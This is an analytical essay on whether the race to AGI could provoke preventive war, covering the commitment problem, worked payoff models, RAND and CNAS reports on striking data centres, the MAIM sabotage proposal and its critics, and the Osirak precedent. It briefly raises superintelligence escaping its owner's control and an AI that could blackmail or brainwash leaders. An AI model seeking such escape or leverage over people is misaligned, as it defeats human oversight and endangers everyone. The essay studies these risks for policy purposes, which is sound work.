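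The witnesses mostly repeated what they had written in 2017. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. In PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, Musk says that he wanted a majority stake and four of the seven board seats only at first, and that new shareholders would have diluted his control. His email of 13 September 2017 supports him. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

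Brockman and Sutskever could have accepted Musk's promise to give up power later if they had believed it. According to Zilis's notes from August 2017, their firm condition was a guarantee that power would be spread out after the first two or three years. They feared that Musk would change his mind once AGI was close, even though they had worked with him for nearly two years. A company that promised to use its AGI only against dangerous projects would have to convince competitors who knew it far less well.

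## Would a rival's progress in AI lead a state to attack first?

Brockman and Sutskever doubted Musk's promise to give up control because he might change his mind once AGI was close. States have the same difficulty with each other, which political scientists call the commitment problem. James Fearon described it in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is destructive, so two states should usually both do better by agreeing on terms than by fighting. But if one state is growing stronger, it cannot guarantee that it won't use its strength later. The other may then prefer to attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if neither has misjudged the other.

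### A worked example

Suppose two states are in dispute over a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. One state is rising because its AI is improving, and the other is declining. If they fight today, the winner keeps the prize in both periods. The declining state wins with probability p1 and loses c1 from the fighting, so war today is worth 2p1 − c1 to it on average.

If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the declining state would win a war with probability p2, at a cost c2. It could get p2 − c2 by fighting then, so the rising state has no reason to give it more than that. The declining state therefore does better by attacking if

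2p1 − c1 > 1 + p2 − c2

In the table, p1 is 0.7 and c2 is 0.1 throughout.

| Case | War today | Most it can get by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make the rival dominant (p2 = 0.1, c1 = 0.1) | 1.3 | 1.0 | Attack |
| AI will make the rival an equal (p2 = 0.5, c1 = 0.1) | 1.3 | 1.4 | Wait |
| AI will make the rival dominant, but it can retaliate with nuclear weapons today (p2 = 0.1, c1 = 1) | 0.4 | 1.0 | Wait |

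In the first case, a deal could leave both states better off. The rising state could hand over the whole prize today and 0.3 of it tomorrow, which would match the 1.3 that the declining state expects from war. The rising state would keep 0.7, while war would give it only 0.5. But the declining state attacks because it knows that the rising state will be strong enough tomorrow to keep everything.

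With a war cost of 0.1, a state gains by attacking only if p2 is below 0.4. A slower shift in power is less dangerous because the rising state can compensate the declining state for each small loss as it happens.

A value of 1 for the harm from nuclear retaliation is probably too low, since a nuclear war would destroy far more than most disputes are worth. If the harm is 10, attacking in the first case is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 3%, though a leader might convince himself that it is that low.

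### Which beliefs make an attack likelier

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. It was written for RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments on security. Burdette and Demelash consider four variables: the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what their downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the paper's main findings in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

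The worked example covers the shift in power and the losses from a war. It assumes that the war would be decisive and that the rival would exploit its strength, but real leaders would have to judge whether each is true.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think that the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last. Even then, leaders might attack only if they believed that their enemies were committed to destroying them and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. The paper rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms, which makes sense given how many conditions must hold at once. This judgement rests on theory and three imagined scenarios, since no state has ever faced this choice.

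The paper's revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also keeps the original's finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The worked example suggests a possible reason. Suppose that a state with AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 today, but only 0.5 once its rival also has AGI. If each war costs 0.1, fighting today is worth 1.7 and waiting is worth at most 1.4, so it attacks. Now suppose that a state without AGI would see its chances fall from 0.5 to 0.1 if its rival got there first. Fighting today is worth 0.9 and waiting up to 1.0, so it can afford to wait. Both states stand to lose 40 percentage points, but the one with AGI is more likely to win the war it would be starting. (The other state would wait only if its rival gave up at least nine-tenths of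 the prize today, and a government about to win the AI race might refuse.)

The finding is a problem for the view that whoever builds a safe AI first should stop everyone else. A state that did this by force would be attacking to preserve a monopoly, even if its only aim was to prevent a disaster. Its rivals would have trouble telling whether it wanted to prevent a disaster or to keep the monopoly for its own sake.

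Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less tempting by spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres, so that no single strike could stop it. This would probably help prevent a war between the United States and China. But it would also make a reckless developer harder to stop by force, so more of the residual risk would remain.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more worried about war. *The Manhattan Trap* criticises the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. Its proponents, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but reply that China and Russia would then see an American project as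 a threat to their survival and might risk a war to stop it.

An all-out nuclear war would be about as bad for China as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. They call such an attack preemptive, although it would really be preventive. They also think non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker might expect a milder response.

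A limited strike changes the calculation in the worked example because it could only stop the rival from pulling ahead, not win the prize. If a successful strike kept p2 at 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.1, it would be worth 0.4. With a 50% chance of success, the strike would be worth 0.2 on average, and a 2% chance of a nuclear war that meant a loss of 10 would cancel that gain. So a limited strike makes sense only to leaders who are very confident that it will stay limited.

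Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they doubt all of them:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide its progress. This would be hard because a project on that scale needs so much power, equipment and staff.
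- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning not to risk an attack. But this requires a very close race, in which neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the research, it will keep up, and the United States will gain little from racing. If American security prevents the theft, China has more reason to attack. Tight security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

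The paper also cites a war game about AI races in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is some evidence that people who fall behind think of using force, but players do not have to live with the consequences of a war.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

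But the result depends on how much a government values winning the race. A government that was sure it could control superintelligence might value winning at 20 instead of 2, and would then race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman put the value at 2 mainly because the winner might lose control of its AI, fight a war during the race, or end up ruled by the few people who control the AI. Aschenbrenner and his allies would see the race as a trust dilemma only if they shared these fears.

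### Would governments really do it?

In discussing Katzke and Futerman's argument, Rendall and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why a preventive war over AI may not happen. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless from outside.

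Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes a similar point about targets in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). The United States and China would each have to hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland, and he thinks neither could do so without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could measure a rival's progress well enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point to launch one. This is an important difference from the worked example, where the declining state knows exactly how strong its rival will be tomorrow.

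Ignorance doesn't always make leaders cautious. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about who was ahead and both expect to win a war. One government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems.

They also think that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid falling decisively behind, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The comparison with Cuba supports both sides. President Kennedy took an enormous risk over a shift in power, but he chose a naval blockade rather than the air strikes that some advisers wanted. He also had photographs of the missiles, whereas a photograph of a data centre would not show whether it was training a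 superintelligence or serving customers.

Taiwan makes a war more plausible, because China claims the island and TSMC's chip factories are there. The AI race could help draw a government into a war there even if it never decided to attack a data centre.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

How tempting an attack would be depends partly on whether AI could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that this is unlikely. Nuclear weapons changed war, in his view, because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It would still have those weapons if AI made the United States many times richer.

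To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. AI might help find them. But thousands of machines would still have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the plan's chances of success.

A near-perfect missile defence would not be enough either. The enemy could use decoys, launch missiles that change direction unpredictably, or hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's cities. Fearon points out that smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

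If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons affect the worked example in two ways. They raise c1, the losses from attacking today. They also keep p2 from falling very far when a state's survival is at stake, because the state could still destroy its enemy's cities tomorrow. A state that fell behind in AI would then have much less to fear from waiting.

Even if he is wrong about future AI, today's arsenals will work until somebody builds an AI that can disable them. So a state that attacks to stop a rival from building one still faces retaliation. The more dangerous case is a state that already has such an AI and believes it can disarm a rival that is about to catch up.

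Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He writes that the only rational course on that premise would be to destroy all work on AI immediately, by force if necessary. He means this to show that the premise is useless for making policy. Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban backed by force, might nevertheless accept much of the conclusion.

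Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and people later turned them into weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule out that a superintelligence could do it. It is a weaker reason for a government to start a war, because it would be accepting a danger it understands well to avoid one it cannot describe.

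Both sides agree that fear could be dangerous in a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he worries more about two states on the edge of war that each suspect the other of preparing to strike first. He also expects AI to matter in fights over less vital territory. For example, it could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

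### Can the leading state reassure its rivals?

The commitment problem would be less serious if the leading state could prove that it would not abuse its strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this if it expected AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage. They want it to convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival.

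In their mathematical model, a promise not to dominate works only if breaking it would hurt the United States more than domination would benefit it. The gains from domination might be so large that ordinary embarrassment would not deter it. Paying a large sum upfront to show good faith doesn't work either, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would gain more from avoiding an attack and so have even more reason to pay.

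Governments also change. Suppose the present American government is sincere, but there is a probability p that it or a successor will turn aggressive by the time the AI is ready. In the model, the adversary attacks if p is greater than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If war would be a tenth as bad as being trampled, the adversary attacks when p is above 10%. An adversary that expects a nuclear war to be as bad as being trampled would never attack, however little it trusted the United States.

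Real adversaries will be less certain about the technology. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. If China gave each of these three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happened, it would put the risk of being trampled at one in eight. Modest reassurance could then bring that estimate below 10%. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is worth trying, even though no promise would be completely convincing.

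Proposals include public commitments and rules requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. A more speculative idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would need to inspect these weapons and check that the United States was not secretly building ordinary ones.

Reassurance from the American government might not be enough, because foreign officials may not distinguish the government from American companies. Patell and Guest cite research on the Chinese military's response to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

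### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that considers attacks on Chinese AI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, was a national security official under President Obama. The report assumes that AGI already exists or is imminent, and examines what the United States and China would do.

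One of its nine recommendations is that American officials rehearse when and how they might step in to keep China from getting AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. It also recommends that the United States set up diplomatic channels with China about AI and find better ways to track progress towards AGI, but it does not recommend bombing.

However, the report discusses bombing as an option. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." It also quotes Stokes's suggestions that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leading country's AGI through infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

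The Chinese news site Guancha gave more details on 4 September in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* ("'Extremely reckless': US think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres", 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*. According to Guancha, the options in the report include preventive strikes before China has AGI. At an online event the day before, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Doing so would at least make officials address Mazarr's question about when an attack could be justified.

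Other parts of the CNAS report weaken the case for striking. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that process is slow, a rival has time to respond and much less reason to attack first. CNAS also concludes that AGI is not, at least so far, the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley.

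In the United States, Wilkins mocked the plan as a "brilliant idea to flatten the competition". William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what China might or might not do with them later. This is the usual objection to preventive war, and it is stronger for AI than for most weapons because a data centre also has many harmless uses.

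Guancha conceded that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing strikes so openly creates hostility. It added that technological competition is no reason for war. This was a news site's comment, not a Chinese government response, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

Still, both headlines made the report sound more aggressive than its recommendations were. A Chinese official who read only the coverage could conclude that Washington was preparing to attack. Critch expects companies to react in a similar way to a rival's leaked plans. A private exercise would carry less of this risk and might also persuade American officials that strikes would not work.

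### Is it dangerous to believe in decisive AI?

If leaders attack because they think AI will be decisive, people who warn them about its power could make war more likely. Clark calls this a trap for AI policy experts, who must either explain how powerful AI could become or keep quiet and hope that its arrival brings stability.

There is a little evidence for this worry. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, and that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures to carry it out. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and the exercises could not show whether the belief caused the aggression or whether hawkish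 people were more likely to hold it. But even without an attack, bypassing normal procedures is dangerous because decisions are rushed and face fewer checks.

Chinese leaders may not hold this belief now. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. If that is right, Americans who talk about winning everything could lead Chinese leaders to fear an outcome they now doubt.

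Keeping leaders ignorant is unlikely to work for long, though. IAPS expects China to follow American AI projects closely, and doubts that the projects' security is good enough to stop this. Leaders who learned about the danger only when a rival was months from superintelligence would have little time to think, and Fearon expects short timelines to increase the risk of panic. Rendall and colleagues add that the complacency that makes war less likely may also lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

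Experts also disagree about whether certainty would help. In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because states would share an understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies that speed leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a state that feared attack would have good reason to be secretive.

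The risk of attack also depends on what leaders believe AI will do. If they expect it to give its owner control of the world, each has a reason to race and to stop the others. If they all expect the owner to lose control of it, none expects to gain by building it, and a promise not to build it becomes much easier to keep. But if only one government believes this, it may want to attack even a rival whose intentions it trusts, because good intentions would not make the rival's AI safe.

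## Would threats of sabotage between states prevent a race or start a war?

If governments might attack a rival's AI project anyway, it may be safer for them to say so in advance, so that nobody starts a project that would provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

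### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival with superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and get everyone killed, so they expect other states to sabotage the project. They claim that this standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists because AI data centres are large, hard to hide and easy to attack. They do not advocate attacks, but they think the pressure to attack exists whether or not anyone has a policy about it, so governments should try to manage it.

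A state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether harsher ones are necessary.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to make this less dangerous. Governments could discuss which projects they would sabotage, allow inspections, and put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also avoid protecting their AI projects so well that rivals would see it as a serious escalation. This would leave a country's most valuable technology open to attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

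### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates only after an enemy attacks, but under MAIM it acts first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to do so.

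A state carrying out a MAIM threat has to judge what a rival's project will become. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, and think MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. Two of their points concern whether a state could identify its attacker and hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible.

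That is true of the risk itself, but it is a problem for the gradual escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild attacks to serve as warnings to a rival that it has gone too far. An anonymous attack works poorly as a warning, because the victim may not know whom to negotiate with, or may think its equipment failed.

### No clear line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI usually improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a government could keep each step too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis adds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that they can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so a red line meant to prevent dangerous AI research might have to cover most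 new models.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without human help. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

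This shows that vague threats can deter. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may have no obvious date. Rendall and colleagues think today's coding agents are arguably an early stage of that change.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misjudge how close a rival was, because spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it said better algorithms had helped it spend much less than its American competitors. Senior American officials said they were surprised.

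A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. Even fairly good spies could make this mistake often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance a rival is making such a bid, and that spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Only 32% of alarms would then be correct.

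Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

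Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect states to rely on spying at first, which is easy while AI companies' security is so weak, and to add inspections later. They are right that governments would misjudge each other anyway, but a government that has publicly promised to act and already planned the attack is more likely to act on a false alarm. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

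Spying for this purpose is also hard to separate from stealing the technology. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article thought that theft might count as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would be less violent than a missile strike, but it would also give one more state a dangerous AI.

### Sabotage that only causes delay

Abecassis doubts that cyberattacks could stop a determined state. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. AI hardware is more varied and more widely spread than those centrifuges were, and its owners could protect much of it by switching off the power. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged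 each other's projects, but he had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development.

*Against racing to AGI* gives a more favourable estimate, that sabotage or a missile strike could stop work at a particular data centre almost at once. These views are compatible, because stopping work at one data centre is much easier than stopping a country's AI work, which Mazarr argues could mean hitting hundreds of sites.

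Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make the related objection that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because the state loses the project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Suppose that a bid for superintelligence costs 1 and success is worth 10. The bid is worth making if its chance of success is above 10%, so sabotage would have to stop more than nine bids out of ten to deter it. If success is worth 100, sabotage would have to stop more than 99 out of 100. This is a problem for MAIM because the belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes states both willing to sabotage each other and very hard to deter.

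A state could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening wider punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks this would be much more dangerous, because strategists usually consider threats to punish an action more likely to escalate than threats to make it fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if a rival kept going. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose safer methods if only the riskiest ones provoked sabotage. If it refused all inspections and built bunkers, other states would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, and a delay could give researchers time to make AI safer. But states would be in a long contest of sabotage, which is less stable than the peace that the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

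### No time to act

If AI could improve itself from a useful research assistant to a superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival might not notice until it was too late. Abecassis thinks that drawing the line at automated research leaves almost no margin for error. Arnold worries that each side would then feel pressure to strike early. A government that expected its rival to attack as soon as the rival suspected a breakthrough might attack first, even if neither had made one.

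Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections the process takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. If it were faster, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to help much more in some fields than in others, so there would never be a moment when an attack made sense. MAIM therefore depends on progress being fast enough to give one state a frightening lead, but slow enough for its rivals to see the lead growing and agree on what to do.

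Abecassis would avoid this problem by moving the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place. Governments could check these more easily than they could judge a model's capabilities. But such limits would also hold up a lot of useful AI that threatens nobody.

### Leaders who doubt the threat

A threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments treat training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as unacceptable. Chinese leaders might not be sure enough of AI's importance to risk a war, and American leaders might think China was bluffing. In a separate analysis for IAPS, Delaney notes that China has often issued "final warnings" that led to nothing.

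The United States could also deter China from carrying out the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear policy, it said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to show that deterrence can work without a clear line. If this threat has protected the power grid, it might protect American data centres too, which would make China's threat to sabotage them less believable.

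Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics underestimate security officials. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, and they need little justification to include AI. Ideas about acceptable force also change. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930. This argument is convincing for espionage and hacking, but much less so for missile strikes, which would require a president or party leader to accept the risk of war.

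If MAIM already describes the world, we should also see more signs of it. Abecassis asks why states restrict exports but don't already threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Defenders could say that nobody has started an intelligence recursion, or that covert sabotage has gone unnoticed, though sabotage that nobody notices doesn't deter anyone.

Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to work if the United States is ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage or attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work.

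The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. The United States might respond by moving its computers underground, so this is not an estimate of the chance of war. But for every three times the plan worked, there would be about two in which one nuclear power attacked another and failed to make it back down.

### Is deterrence better than racing?

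Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are willing to consider deterrence because they think racing is worse. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race would undermine the research meant to make AI safe. Tests that show a model is dangerous are of little use if its developer can't stop without falling behind. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

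They prefer cooperation, and add only that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could help. They expect deterrence to slow AI development rather than stop it for good, and accept that deterrence could lead to military escalation.

They describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The first two rows of the table show the payoffs after allowing for the dangers of a race. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the rest of the example is illustrative.

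Suppose a state that holds back will sabotage a rival that races, and the sabotage works 60% of the time. If it works, the racer gets 2 and the other state gets 3. If it fails, the racer gets 4 and the other state gets 0, as before.

| Choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, no sabotage | 3 | 0 |
| Race, no sabotage | 4 | 1 |
| Hold back and sabotage a rival that races | 3 | 1.8 |
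| Race and risk sabotage | 2.8 | 1 |

If sabotage carries no risk of war, holding back is better whatever the rival does. But suppose each act of sabotage has a 10% chance of starting a war that lowers each side's payoff by 10. The payoff from holding back and sabotaging a racing rival then falls from 1.8 to 0.8. A state that trusts its rival to hold back should still hold back, but one that expects its rival to race should now race too. This is a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. If the chance of war is above 18%, a state would do better to accept defeat than to carry out its threat of sabotage, and a rival that knows this has no reason to hold back.

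### Surviving a rival's lead

Some researchers at RAND would rather prepare to live with a rival's lead than threaten to prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI weapons. These measures are meant to ensure that the United States avoids disaster whoever is ahead and that its leaders still have choices in a world with advanced AI, not to win the race or slow it down.

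Mazarr has a similar plan, which adds a formal promise not to attack China's AI projects. He would also have the United States keep investing in its own AI and gather better intelligence on China's, so that no lead, real or imagined, caused panic. RAND has also published an argument that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could later overtake the winner if they better withstand the accidents and disruption the technology causes.

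Rideout avoids the most dangerous part of MAIM, because nobody has to decide when to attack. It also works if the rival's project turns out to be harmless. However, it depends on a country being able to survive its rival's lead. A country can prepare for better drones or more cyberattacks, but it may not survive a rival's superintelligence that escapes control, and Rideout would do nothing to stop the rival from building one. Mazarr argues that dangers will build up gradually, giving countries time to adapt. If he is wrong, his plan leaves much of the risk in place.

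The two approaches also conflict, because Frelinger and Mueller want AI projects that can survive an attack, whereas MAIM depends on projects being vulnerable to one. If the United States dispersed and protected its data centres for purely defensive reasons, China might think it was preparing to race without fear of sabotage.

### When the threat would be stabilising

A threat to sabotage superintelligence projects would be most stabilising if the threatened state could stop its own project and still feel safe, so the state making the threat has to limit its own project too. If China attacked American projects while rushing ahead with its own, the United States would have a strong reason to fight. Delaney thinks China might agree to slow down too, since a government frightened enough to attack a rival's project would probably accept limits on its own in return. The threat would then help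 to enforce a bargain, and both sides would want inspections to show that they were keeping it.

They would also need a limit that inspectors could check well before anyone was close to superintelligence, which favours Abecassis's limits on chips and compute. And they would need ways to stop a project that were reliable but unlikely to start a war. The concentration of AI in large data centres helps with this for now, but it will help less if developers learn to train powerful models on smaller or more scattered computers.

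Such a bargain would also have to hold for countries that are far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Russia has little AI for others to sabotage, so the threat would not be mutual. The leading countries would have to deter it another way, or offer it enough of the benefits of AI that it would rather wait.

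## What happened when states attacked rivals' nuclear programmes?

States have been attacking each other's nuclear programmes since 1942, usually because they feared what a rival could do once it had the bomb. No state is known to have bombed a rival's data centres to slow its AI, so these attacks are the best evidence available on how much time prevention gains and what the victim does next.

### Osirak

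On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for nuclear bombs. Israel had already asked France to cancel the sale, and Israeli agents had blown up reactor parts stored in a French warehouse. Some of Begin's senior colleagues, including the head of military intelligence, doubted that Iraq could build a bomb.

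Iraq would have struggled to make a bomb secretly with its Osirak reactor. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make in a year. The Israeli estimate was 8 kg, the French 4 kg, the Iraqi 2 kg and the CIA's 1 kg. Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kg. To get that much, Iraq would have had to move heavy, radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians were at the site every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would have come every two to four weeks. If either group had noticed anything suspicious, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

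After the American invasion of 2003, researchers could interview the Iraqi scientists. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used these interviews and other new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that the strike had set off a secret nuclear weapons programme. Saddam had wanted a bomb for years, but he did not give anyone the staff, money or organisation to build one until September 1981, three months after the strike.

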